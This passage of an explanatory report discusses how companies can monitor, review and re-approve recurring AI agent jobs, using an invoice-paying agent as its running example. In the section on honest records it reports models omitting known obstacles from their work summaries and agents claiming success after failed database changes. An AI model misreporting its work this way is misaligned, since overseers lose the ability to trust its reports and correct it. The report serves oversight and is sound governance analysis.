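3. It calculates how much the count should vary by chance. The standard deviation is √(120 × 0.125 × 0.875), or about 3.6.
4. It sets limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at roughly 4 and 26.
5. It sounds an alarm in any week with 26 or more, or with 4 or fewer.

The lower limit is easy to forget, but it would catch a new model that leaves only 3 invoices for the clerk.

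If the job is stable, chance alone would set off this alarm in about 0.4% of weeks, or about once every five years. But the chart is slow to detect modest shifts. If the average rose from 15 to 20, the weekly figure would have about a 9% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the alarm would take about eleven weeks on average to go off.

A cumulative-sum alarm is faster because it adds up small excesses. The company chooses a reference value halfway between the normal average and the shift it wants to detect, here 17.5. Each week it updates a running total:

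new total = old total + this week's count − 17.5

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, here 12.

| Week | Left for the clerk | Count minus 17.5 | Running total |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 16 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 22 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 20 | 2.5 | 12.5, alarm |

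No week in the table comes near 26, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. A lower threshold would catch the shift sooner but produce more false alarms. To catch a fall in the count, the company needs a second running total that works in the other direction.

False alarms hardly matter for one job, but they add up across many. A company with 500 weekly jobs, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per run, averages five false alarms a week, or 260 a year, even when nothing is wrong. If one job a week does break and triggers its alarm, five of every six alarms are still false. If the company tracks five separate measures per job, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly 25 jobs a week will have one. The company then has to loosen the limits, keep the sensitive alarms for jobs that can do serious damage, or accept that people will stop taking alarms seriously.

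These alarms have weaknesses that better tuning can't fix. If the job was already making mistakes during the baseline weeks, those mistakes become part of the baseline. If the company recalculates the baseline every quarter, slow drift becomes part of it too, so the chart's limits should stay where they were at the last human approval. Some results also arrive late. If the first sign of trouble is a supplier's complaint six weeks after a wrong payment, the job has already processed another 720 invoices.

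### Whether the record is honest

The calculations so far also assume that runs recorded as clean really were clean. In Claude Code, the history of a cloud task can be filtered by "Succeeded", "Failed" and "Cancelled". Anthropic explains that "Succeeded" means the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, not that Claude did the work. An invoice run that never reached the bank and paid nobody could therefore be labelled "Succeeded". Only the run's transcript shows whether a tool was missing, a network request was blocked or Claude couldn't finish.

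The labels can also make a successful run look unsuccessful. Archiving its session changes the label to "Cancelled", so a count of labels reflects archiving as well as crashes.

Reading the agent's own summary is better, but the summary may leave out problems. According to the part of OpenAI's system card reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the two models OpenAI released in November 2026 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. So after an upgrade, the weekly summaries could mention fewer problems even if the work stays the same.

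An agent may also fail without realizing it, leaving nothing in its session that looks like a failure. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database. Averaged across models, about 10% of failures were mainly due to a change that succeeded but left the records in the wrong state, and the agent sometimes reported that all was well. For Claude Opus 5 the share was 2%. More often, agents failed to recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, and some carried on as if the step had worked.

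The remedy is a record that the agent doesn't write. Hsu and colleagues grade claims by the evidence behind them. An "asserted" claim, the lowest level, rests on the company's own documents. A "validated" claim has passed tests on the working system, and a "verified" claim has passed the same tests run by a qualified outsider. The agent's weekly summaries are assertions, even if there are forty or fifty of them.

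For the invoice job, the clerk can check 20 of the 120 invoices each week, chosen at random, against the bank statement and the orders. Suppose the clerk does this for a year and finds nothing wrong. If there had been 17 or more wrong payments that year, the chance of missing them all would have been under 5%, so the manager can be fairly confident that there were at most 16. The earlier reasoning required errors to be independent, but this reasoning holds even if they came in clusters, because the clerk chooses the invoices at random. It does depend on the clerk recognising a wrong payment when checking it.

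A record with no reported failures could still include sixteen wrong payments. If each occurred in a different run, almost a third of the year's runs would contain one. The 5.6% bound on the failure rate assumed that someone would notice every failure.

### The dispute over earned autonomy

Many people still favor earned autonomy, in which an agent starts with little authority and gains more, with less supervision, as its good record grows. Companies treat new employees this way, and Zhang and Zhang acknowledge its appeal for agents. If the manager grants broad permission on the first day, later versions of the agent inherit authority that nobody assessed them for. If the permission is narrow and never changes, it eventually blocks useful work, or the agent asks for confirmation so often that people tire of answering. Letting authority follow performance looks like a way to avoid both problems.

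Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real work, and that these minimums should be higher for agents that work more independently. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works on its own. They also warn that people can game the scores and that a good score does not guarantee safe behaviour.

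The main reply, which Zhang and Zhang also make, is that the agent partly produces its own evidence. This matters even if the agent is honest. The invoice job decides which invoices to pay and which to leave for the clerk, so its payment record mainly covers the ones it judged easy. If the company responds to a good record by letting the job pay more of the doubtful invoices, it extends the job's authority to cases the record mostly leaves out.

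A record earned under supervision can also overstate how reliable the agent is on its own. Suppose a clerk releases every payment the agent prepares for six months and quietly corrects a few. If the company then proposes to remove the clerk because the bank statements are clean, it is relying on a record the clerk helped produce. A fairer test would assess the payments as the agent prepared them, before any correction.

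Supporters of earned autonomy can answer that firms promote human employees, who also write their own reports and choose which problems to pass on. But an employee who did well last year is still the same person, whereas the agent may be running on a new model within months. The company would then have to decide again how much the old runs count.

As a compromise, Zhang and Zhang let a good record raise the job's authority, but only up to the fixed effect ceiling. The clerk's random checks could count as independent evidence if the clerk chooses the invoices and the agent can't edit the results.

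For the invoice job, a year of clean checks could reasonably justify raising the payment limit from $1,000 to $3,000, under a $5,000 ceiling, or reducing the clerk's sample from 20 invoices to 10. It couldn't replace a fresh approval after a new model arrives, because a person has to decide how much the old runs should count. It also doesn't show whether the company still needs the job.

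## Approvals that expire on a date

Since the invoice job was approved in January, the company has hired a clerk, and the assistant who phoned suppliers has left. The hiring doesn't show up in the job's weekly results, and the departure didn't change any tool definition. If that approval expires in July, somebody has to look at the job again even though nothing has raised an alarm.

Security teams call this recertification. At set intervals, someone confirms that a permission is still needed and still right, or the permission ends. Recertification can catch a change that nobody detected, because the reviewer looks at the job as it is now. It can also catch a forgotten job, but only if the permission ends when nobody responds. For example, a reminder sent to a manager who has left the company won't stop the job, but an expiry date will.

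### A loop that deletes itself

Recurring tasks in an open Claude Code session expire after seven days, the clearest example of a built-in expiry date among current AI products. The task runs one last time and then deletes itself, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Resuming an old session doesn't bring an expired task back. The limit was shorter in March, when the blogger the-gigi (2026) gave it as three days in *Claude Code Deep Dive*.

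A loop that expires after seven days runs about 2,000 times if it is scheduled every five minutes, but only about once if it is scheduled weekly. If the invoice job expired this way, the manager would have to set it up again for almost every batch of payments.

Anthropic directs users to cloud and desktop tasks for longer-lasting work, and it describes no similar expiry for either. The expiry therefore applies to loops, which need it least because they normally stop when their session closes. A cloud task keeps running after the user has shut the laptop and forgotten about it. This makes obvious commercial sense, since people choose a durable schedule when they want it to last, but a company can still set its own expiry date.

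### Access reviews, federal systems and phones

PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment-card data, requires them to review every user account and its access rights at least every six months. The reviewer checks that the access still suits the person's work, and management confirms the result. For accounts that software uses, the business decides how often to review them through a risk analysis.

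The standard would cover the invoice job only if the job touched card data, but the distinction between people's accounts and software's accounts is useful. Suppose the job works through the finance manager's own account. A reviewer would see a finance manager with access to the bank, which is normal, and could approve that access without learning that an AI agent uses the same account. The company therefore needs to list the job separately, even if the job has no account of its own.

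The US government has moved away from fixed expiry dates for its IT systems. Circular A-130, the White House budget office's policy on federal information, used to require an official to reauthorise each system at least every three years. The 2016 version favours ongoing authorisation, in which the agency monitors the system's security continuously and the official keeps deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Under NIST SP 800-37, the government's guide to this process, an official can drop the expiry date only if the monitoring is good enough to support those decisions. The official still reviews the evidence at set intervals and after certain events. A company that barely monitors its invoice job therefore can't cite this as a precedent for having no expiry date.

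Since Android 11, released in 2020, Google's phone software has automatically withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as microphone access, from apps the owner hasn't used for a few months. The owner can grant them again when they return to the app.

### Renewing access to bank data every 90 days

Europe and Britain have tried a short renewal period for the approvals that millions of people give to budgeting apps and online accounting services. These services can collect a customer's balances and recent transactions from several banks, often while the customer is doing something else, so they are a fair comparison for a recurring AI job, although they only read the accounts.

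PSD2, an EU payments law, requires "strong customer authentication" whenever someone views a payment account online, either directly or through such a service. The customer has to prove their identity in at least two ways, for example with a password and a phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which wrote the detailed rules, thought that a check at every access would make these services unworkable as businesses. It therefore created an exemption, which from September 2019 let a bank skip the check if the customer had passed it at the first access and at least every 90 days after that. Britain had the same rule and kept it after leaving the EU.

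The exemption was optional for banks. The EBA's *Final Report on draft RTS amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) describes how some banks required a check every 90 days, others more often, and others every time. A customer with accounts at several banks had to pass a separate check at each one, often on different days.

Many customers didn't renew. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed changing the rule in January 2021, in *Changes to the SCA-RTS and to the guidance* (2021). In that document, one "well-established" provider reported that its rate of customer loss had risen from 6.9% before the 90-day checks to 44%, although most customers said they were satisfied with the product. The final policy statement, published in November under the same title, cites unnamed trade associations, which reported that around 20–40% of customers were lost at the 90-day mark and that between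 35% and 87% stopped using the services because of the checks.

All of these numbers come from providers or trade bodies, and providers had a commercial interest in loosening the rule. The FCA doesn't explain how they counted, or what period the 6.9% and the 44% cover. The figures also combine customers who had lost interest or forgotten they were sharing their data, for whom the expiry worked as intended, with customers who wanted the service but didn't get through the check. The FCA believed that customers often failed to renew because of the check, which took place on the bank's own pages, where the provider could do little to make it easier.

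An unwanted lapse could do harm, because a customer who didn't notice the disconnection might rely on an old balance and spend money they no longer had. One provider told the FCA that disconnections had put three-quarters of its small-business customers at risk of cashflow problems.

The FCA saw little risk of unauthorised access, partly because a provider already has to identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate. The FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021) estimates that a change would cost firms a one-off £1.6 million for IT and £1.7 million for managing the change. It gives no figure for the benefit because the FCA knew of no data that could predict how many more customers would stay.

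### Two ways to loosen the rule

The FCA kept the 90-day interval but no longer requires banks to repeat the identity check when a customer uses one of these services. Instead, the provider must ask the customer at least every 90 days whether they still agree to share their data. According to the law firm Linklaters, the exemption took effect on March 26, 2022, and providers had another four months to start asking.

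Several providers wanted continued use, or a failure to opt out, to count as agreement. The FCA insisted on explicit consent because inactive customers might otherwise keep sharing data without realising it. If a customer doesn't answer, the provider must stop collecting data, but it can start again once the customer agrees. One answer can cover several accounts if the request names them all.

The British rule applies to data that a provider collects in the background, without the customer actively asking for it. The date matters there because background collection doesn't show whether the customer is still using the service, whereas someone who opens the app and requests a balance clearly is. The invoice job also runs in the background.

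The EU kept the identity check but made it less frequent. In October 2021 the EBA proposed extending the interval from 90 days to 180, and it received 1,278 responses in four weeks. Some respondents wanted to keep 90 days because a longer gap might give fraudsters more time, while others asked for a year or more. The EBA settled on 180 days to balance security against innovation and competition. It also made the exemption compulsory, so a bank can require a check sooner only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or unauthorised access. Some respondents wanted no renewal at all, but the EBA could not grant this because PSD2 requires the check.

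It's hard to tell which approach worked better. The number of people in Britain using these and related payment services doubled from one million to two million between January and September 2020, under the old rule, and the FCA now counts over 16 million active users. Since usage was already growing with the 90-day checks in place, the later growth doesn't prove that removing them helped. Complaints also continued, and Credit Connect's *FCA outlines new open finance measures* quotes an industry call to review the 90-day rule because it causes friction and drop-off.

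Both systems are changing again. According to A&O Shearman's *UK modernising payment services regulation*, the British government has committed to revoking the authentication provisions in its payment regulations so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that the EU's new payments regulation, on which negotiators reached political agreement in November 2025, requires dashboards where customers can see, withdraw or restore access. A dashboard helps customers who wonder what they are sharing, but it does little for those who have forgotten the service exists.

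The British change is the more useful model for the invoice job because the company would ask the manager whether the job is still needed. If the manager only had to type a password every three months to keep the job running, the company would learn only who was at the keyboard.

### How long should the interval be?

Ninety days and 180 days were both compromises. A company can do a little better for its own jobs by comparing the cost of reviewing with the cost of leaving a stale approval in force. The calculation needs three numbers:

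- **c** is the cost of one review.
- **λ** (lambda) is how many times a year the approval goes stale, on average, without anything else catching it.
- **h** is the harm per year for as long as the approval is stale.

Let T be the time between reviews, in years. The company carries out 1/T reviews a year, which cost c/T. If the approval can go stale at any moment between two reviews, it will on average have to wait half an interval for the next one. The expected harm per year is therefore h × λ × T/2, and the total is

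yearly cost = c/T + hλT/2

Short intervals make the c/T part large, and long ones make the hλT/2 part large. The total is lowest where the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/hλ)

As an illustration, suppose a review of the invoice job takes two hours and costs $150, the approval goes stale once every two years (λ = 0.5), and a stale approval leads to $2,000 of wrong payments a week, or $104,000 a year. Then T is √(300/52,000), or about 0.076 years, so the manager should review the job every 28 days, at a total cost of about $3,950 a year.

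| Time between reviews | Reviews per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| One week | $7,800 | $500 | $8,300 |
| 28 days | $1,960 | $1,990 | $3,950 |
| Three months | $600 | $6,500 | $7,100 |
| Six months | $300 | $13,000 | $13,300 |
| One year | $150 | $26,000 | $26,150 |

The inputs are guesses, but the answer doesn't depend heavily on them. Because of the square root, overestimating the harm fourfold only halves the interval, and reviewing twice as often as necessary raises the total cost by 25%. For this job, any interval from two to eight weeks would be reasonable, but a yearly review would be too infrequent unless the real harm were far smaller than estimated.

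The formula assumes that every review finds the problem. Reviewers often wave permissions through, so suppose a review catches a stale approval only with probability q. On average it then takes 1/q reviews to catch it. The wait for the earliest of these is still half an interval, and each of the others adds a whole one, so the average time spent stale is

T/2 + (1/q − 1)T = (1/q − 1/2)T

This replaces T/2 in the cost formula. If each review has a one in five chance of catching a stale approval (q = 0.2), the approval stays in force for 4.5 intervals on average instead of half of one. The best interval falls to about 9 days, and the yearly cost triples to about $11,850. Even with reviews that frequent, a stale approval would last about six weeks on average.

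Improving the review is usually better than repeating a poor one more often. Suppose that replacing a two-hour review with a four-hour one, at $300 per review, raised the chance of catching a stale approval from one in five to four in five. The best interval would then be about 32 days and the yearly cost about $6,840. The company would pay twice as much for each review but save around $5,000 a year overall.

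The formula leaves out the main lesson of the bank-data case, which is that a renewal can end a permission people still want. If there is a 5% chance at each date that nobody answers in time, and the resulting interruption costs $2,000 in late fees and manual work, the average cost of each review rises by $100. With reviews that catch everything, c goes from $150 to $250 and the best interval from 28 days to 36. A difficult renewal process is therefore a reason for longer intervals, as the EBA concluded, though making the process easier would be better.

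Other assumptions are harder to correct. The formula assumes that an approval is equally likely to go stale at any time, but a company may know that staff leave in the summer or that supplier contracts change in January. It also assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it works badly for a job whose main danger is one huge payment. A lower payment limit would help more there than an earlier expiry date. The formula treats each failure to notice a problem as independent, but a reviewer who misses something once may well miss it every time. It also somewhat overstates the harm for the longest intervals, because an approval that is already stale can't go stale again.

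The value of λ depends on the company's other checks. If checks on tools and staff changes caught four out of five stale approvals immediately, λ would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the best interval would rise from 28 days to 62. The US government takes roughly this approach with its agencies, accepting longer intervals when monitoring is better. Approvals still need an expiry date because nothing else detects the remaining fifth of the changes.

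### Risk tiers, staggered dates and expiry after disuse

The usual complaint about expiry dates is that they ignore risk. If every job has a six-month date, the one that summarises bug reports gets as much attention as the one that pays bills. The company can address this by sorting jobs by risk into tiers with different review intervals, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much those intervals should differ. These figures are illustrative and assume that reviews catch everything.

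| Job | Cost of a review | Times stale per year | Harm per year while stale | Interval |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Summarises bug reports | $50 | 0.5 | $500 | 231 days |
| Answers routine customer emails | $100 | 1 | $10,000 | 52 days |
| Pays supplier invoices | $150 | 0.5 | $104,000 | 28 days |

A stale approval for the invoice job does about 200 times as much harm as one for the bug summaries, but the invoice job needs a review only about eight times as often. A company that set how often it reviews each job in direct proportion to harm would waste a lot of time reviewing its riskiest jobs.

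A job's tier can also go out of date. If someone gives the bug-report job a tool for deleting reports, the job stays in the lowest tier until its next review, which could be seven months away. Software can prevent this by setting the tier from the job's current permissions, so that any job able to send money goes straight into the highest tier.

**Dates also bunch reviews together.** Suppose a company sets up 40 jobs in one January project and gives each a six-month date. All 40 reviews fall due in July. At two hours each, they take one person two full weeks, and that person is likely to hurry. If the company instead gives the initial approvals different lengths, from a few weeks to six months, the later reviews can arrive at about three every two weeks. The EBA faced a similar choice when its new rule began, and it let customers' existing 90-day periods run out. It decided that requiring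 every customer of these services to pass an identity check on the same day would confuse people who had just renewed and might cut some of them off by accident.

Staggering dates also has a drawback, as bank customers found when each of their banks asked on a different day. The FCA left it to providers to consider aligning a customer's dates. It makes sense to review AI jobs together when they rely on the same facts. If the invoice job and a job that updates supplier records both depend on someone confirming bank details by phone, a reviewer can ask the accounts team once whether that still happens. Unrelated jobs can have separate dates.

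An expiry date can also become a formality. A Claude Code user can ask Claude in one sentence to cancel a loop and create it again, without reading anything the loop has produced. If a company has a rule that renews every approval on its last day, its approvals never expire, even though it still does the paperwork. The FCA tried to avoid this by refusing to treat continued use as consent.

Expiry after disuse reduces the number of decisions people have to make, which leaves more time for the ones that need thought. It works well on phones because an app that nobody opens is probably one that nobody wants. But a recurring job runs by itself, so the invoice job would look busy every week even if nobody used its work. The clock therefore has to measure use by people. The company could count the weeks since anyone last opened the job's summary or dealt with an invoice that it left for the clerk.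 After eight weeks without either, the job would go to a person for review, even if its approval had not reached its expiry date.

That would find the job whose summaries go to a mailbox nobody reads, but not the stale approval of a manager who reads every summary and doesn't know that the phone calls have stopped. Approvals therefore still need an ordinary expiry date. Some jobs also have long quiet periods for good reason. A job that prepares tax forms once a year would look abandoned by March, so the company should review it shortly before each run instead.

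## Approvals that end when something changes

With an expiry date, the finance manager has to review the invoice job even if nothing has changed. The company could instead let the approval run until something changes. Nobody would then spend two hours checking an unchanged job, and someone would review a new model in the week it arrives. But an ordinary month brings new purchase orders, a renewed bank credential, a supplier's redesigned invoice and perhaps an edit to the prompt. Stopping the job for all of these would make little sense, so somebody has to decide which changes require fresh approval.

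IT departments have made this kind of decision for decades, and so have the regulators of cloud services, medical software and nuclear plants.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, sorts changes into three types. The latest version keeps all three, according to ITIL v5 Compass, an unofficial summary.

A standard change is a routine change that the company authorises once, as a type. *Change Management*, a university guide from Metro State, lists its requirements: a defined trigger, documented tasks known to work, authority given in advance, and usually low risk.

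Each normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation, with more scrutiny for riskier changes. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a designated "change authority" makes the decision. A change advisory board may advise on high-impact changes, but ITIL 4 encourages companies to rely more on peer review and automated tests.

An emergency change has to happen at once to deal with a serious incident, so it may get less assessment beforehand.

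| Type | Illustrative change to the invoice job | Who decides |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Standard | IT replaces an expired bank credential with one that gives the same access | Nobody, if IT follows the written steps |
| Standard | A known supplier redesigns its invoice | Nobody, if the job reads five samples correctly |
| Normal, low risk | The job runs on Thursdays instead of Fridays | The clerk |
| Normal, high risk | A new model replaces the old one | The finance manager, after a replay test |
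| Emergency | Criminals take over a supplier's email account, and someone blocks payments to that supplier | Whoever is at work, and the manager reviews it the next day |

In Giva's *ITIL and Change Enablement*, a software vendor's guide, a change manager sets requirements, and once a type of change meets them, later requests of that type are approved automatically. Suppose the company treats the first ten redesigned invoices as normal changes and all ten go well. Those ten successes are weak evidence, because by the arithmetic used earlier for clean runs, they can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. A better reason to approve these changes in advance is that failure usually does little harm, since a job that can't read a new layout leaves the invoice for the clerk.

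Giva describes standard changes as ones that never cause an incident, so by that criterion a single incident would end the advance approval. vsdevknowledge's *Change Management*, a set of study notes, is less strict, and says a type of change that becomes riskier may become a normal change. Suppose a supplier's new layout puts a customer number where the order number was, and the job pays two invoices against the wrong orders. The company should resume reviewing every new layout until it has added a case like this to the test. It should also recheck the layouts that passed the old test, since they may have the same fault.

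According to the same notes, emergency changes often fail. For the invoice job, it makes sense to allow emergency changes readily when they stop payments and to be strict about those that keep payments going. Blocking a supplier by mistake costs a late fee. Switching to an untested model on the day the old one shuts down is far more dangerous, and is an emergency only because nobody acted on the provider's notice.

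ITIL leaves each company to decide where low risk ends. Four sets of government rules draw that line in more detail.

### Cloud services for the US government

NIST SP 800-37, the guide that lets federal officials drop expiry dates when monitoring is good enough, also lists events that should prompt a new review of a system. They include new information about threats, a rise in the number of problems that monitoring finds, and a significant change to the system or its surroundings. Replacing the official who authorised the system is also a trigger, even if the system has not changed. The invoice company could do the same by having a new finance manager reapprove the job.

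FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for certifying cloud services, quotes NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", which leaves a lot open to interpretation. Providers used to have to request approval for such changes, but in February 2026 FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that they could give notice instead. The detailed rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), followed in June and become compulsory in stages into 2027.

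| Type of change | Example from the rules | What the provider must do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches, new access tokens | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on government data | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, after finishing, and after checking the result |
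| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to another class | Get a new assessment |

In an emergency, the provider can make even a transformative change first, then supply the notices and complete the assessment afterwards.

Every notice must include the type of change, the reason for choosing that type, and the name and title of the person who approved the change. The provider also keeps records of how it evaluated changes, and FedRAMP can request those records. If a provider is under a formal corrective plan, FedRAMP can require it to seek advance approval again, much as a standard change loses its status after an incident.

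A new model can count as adaptive because FedRAMP is mainly concerned with the security of government data. The invoice company is instead concerned that a new model could decide on 240 invoices before the finance manager heard of it, because ten business days covers two payment runs.

### Medical software with a plan for its own changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including AI software that, for example, examines pictures of skin lesions. The makers of such software often want to retrain it on new data. Since a change in the law in December 2022, they have been able to ask for approval of specified future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts:

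- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will control the risks.

A plan for the invoice job might permit edits to the matching instructions. The protocol could require the job to process the 500 saved invoices five times without paying a forger or a wrong account, and without sending the clerk more than 20 invoices a week. Under the impact assessment, the clerk might check twice the usual random sample for the first month.

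The plan covers a change only if it lists that change and the maker carries it out as the protocol requires. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the version the FDA reissued in August 2025, also stress that the maker has to follow the plan exactly. So if an edited prompt leads to one forgery being paid in the replay, the company can't decide that one forgery is acceptable and go ahead. It has to fix the prompt or ask the manager.

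This is a transition envelope with a test attached to each item, which makes it much safer than a bare list. A list that said only "the prompt may change" would permit a terrible prompt. The fixed pass mark also protects the manager from the temptation to explain away a disappointing result.

The FDA can enforce the conditions of its approval, while the invoice company has to hold itself to its own. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, its device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the agency can go to court or seize the product.

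The method also depends on knowing in advance what will change. A maker who plans to retrain on more pictures of the same kind can describe the change precisely. A company that wants advance approval for whatever model its provider releases next year can write a test, but can't say much about the change or its risks. That is another reason for a person to read the replay results when a job that pays bills gets a new model.

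### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires certain "high-risk" AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale or into use. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". As CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains, this means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that does at least one of two things: it affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. (CERRE is a research centre, and the series that includes this paper had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others.)

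The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exemption for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as automatic adaptation in how the system carries out its functions. That description fits software that adjusts itself to user feedback better than it fits a provider replacing one model with another.

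CERRE gives the example of a retailer that screens job applications with a vendor's software. The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the predictions changes significantly. This change may be substantial, depending on whether the first assessment anticipated it or the learning exemption covers it. In another variant, the personnel department lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may have changed.

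The vendor can reduce the number of later changes that need a new assessment by covering more changes in the first one, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A finance manager who is tired of reviews could do the same by writing a very broad list of permitted changes in January.

A new assessment can be limited to what changed. CERRE cites EU guidance on product rules under which the maker needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. The same approach makes sense for the invoice job, where a new bank connection requires testing payments but not retesting whether the model can read a blurry scan.

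The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The National Law Review gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028. Paying suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses, so the company can use the test but doesn't have to. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial change.

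### "More than a minimal increase" at a nuclear plant

American nuclear operators make many changes to their plants without asking the regulator, under a federal rule called *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59). The rule's baseline is the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures and the analyses showing that they will work.

An operator needs permission if the change requires new technical specifications in the licence, or if it meets any of eight criteria. Four cover known dangers, and apply if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two more apply if the change could cause an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result, from any in the report. The seventh protects the design limits for the barriers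 that hold in radioactive material.

The eighth covers changes to the method of analysis. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explained in the Federal Register (1999) that an operator could otherwise revise the analysis first, and then find that a change to the plant passes under the revised version. The invoice company could do the same without bad intent. Someone might remove the forgeries from the 500 saved invoices because they look unrealistic, and a month later the new model would get a perfect score without being tested on any forgeries. Edits to the test therefore need at least as much scrutiny as edits to the job.

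Before 1999 an operator had to ask for approval whenever a risk "may be increased". The NRC concluded that strict readings of this wording had created a heavy burden with no clear safety benefit. Some commenters found the word "minimal" in the new wording too vague and asked for numerical limits, but the NRC kept a standard that rests mostly on judgement. An increase too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate doesn't count.

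For each change made without permission, the operator writes down why permission wasn't needed. The operator sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months and keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

The NRC is now loosening the rule. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that guidance effective June 11, 2026 accepts an alternative to the criteria. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July proposal that would let operators use risk calculations, such as the estimated frequency of reactor core damage, to show that an increase is minimal. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commission around the end of the year.

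The same proposal would remove the 20-year expiry date of early site permits, which settle in advance whether a site is suitable for a reactor. The NRC argues that the need to renew is unrelated to any change in the site. But time-sensitive findings would still expire after 20 years unless the permit holder updated them.

### One new model under four rules

The four rules give different answers to the same event. Here each one applies, by analogy, to a new model for the invoice job.

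| Rule | Can the company switch without asking the manager first? |
| :- | :- |
| FedRAMP | Yes, if supplier data goes nowhere new, with notice within 10 business days afterwards |
| FDA | Yes, if the manager's plan lists new models and this one passes the tests fixed in advance |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the first assessment foresaw the switch or the switch doesn't affect compliance |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | Yes, if a written evaluation finds at most a minimal increase in wrong payments and no new kind of wrong payment |

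The nuclear test suits the invoice job best. In the earlier replay, the new model did as well as the old one on average, but it paid two forged invoices that the old model had left for the clerk, which is a more than minimal increase in a known danger.

The rules share a structure. Each starts from a recorded description that somebody has assessed, and each sets the criteria for sorting changes before anyone proposes one. The organisation that wants the change makes the first decision and must keep records that an outsider can check. Only FedRAMP's rules expressly require the name of the person who approved the change. The invoice company should copy this, because a manager who finds "approved by IT" in the log won't know whom to ask.

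The company can fit its own version on one page. The clerk, who has no stake in getting a change through quickly, takes each proposed change through these questions in order:

1. Does it raise the effect ceiling, or let the job do something of a new kind, such as send email? If so, the job needs a fresh approval.
2. Could it cause a kind of wrong payment that nobody considered in January? If so, the job needs a fresh approval.
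3. Is it on the list of standard changes, and has it passed the test on that list? If so, it goes ahead and the clerk logs it.
4. Otherwise, it waits until the manager has decided on that change.

The second question is the hardest, and the clerk will sometimes get it wrong. When in doubt, the clerk can ask the manager, which takes less time than undoing a payment.

### Do approval boards prevent failures?

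The best-known evidence on this comes from DORA, a research group now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. It groups their teams mainly by how often they release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from a failure, and what share of changes fail.

*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports that approval by someone outside the team, such as a manager or a board, was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report, based on about 1,000 responses, found that people whose organisations required this kind of approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It also found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failures.

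The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it seems. Waiting for a board takes time, and speed is a large part of how DORA defines performance, so organisations that wait would score worse even if their boards did excellent work. The lowest-performing group was also small, about 12% of respondents.

The result on failures matters more for a job that pays bills, but it has weaknesses too. Respondents estimated their own team's failure rate and described its approval process in the same survey, and companies weren't randomly assigned boards. A company that has had serious failures may set up a board because of them. If the board then brought its failures down to the average, the survey would show no difference. DORA also counts how many changes fail without measuring how serious the failures are, so a board that delayed 200 harmless changes and stopped one that would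 have paid a forger $500,000 would seem to have done little good.

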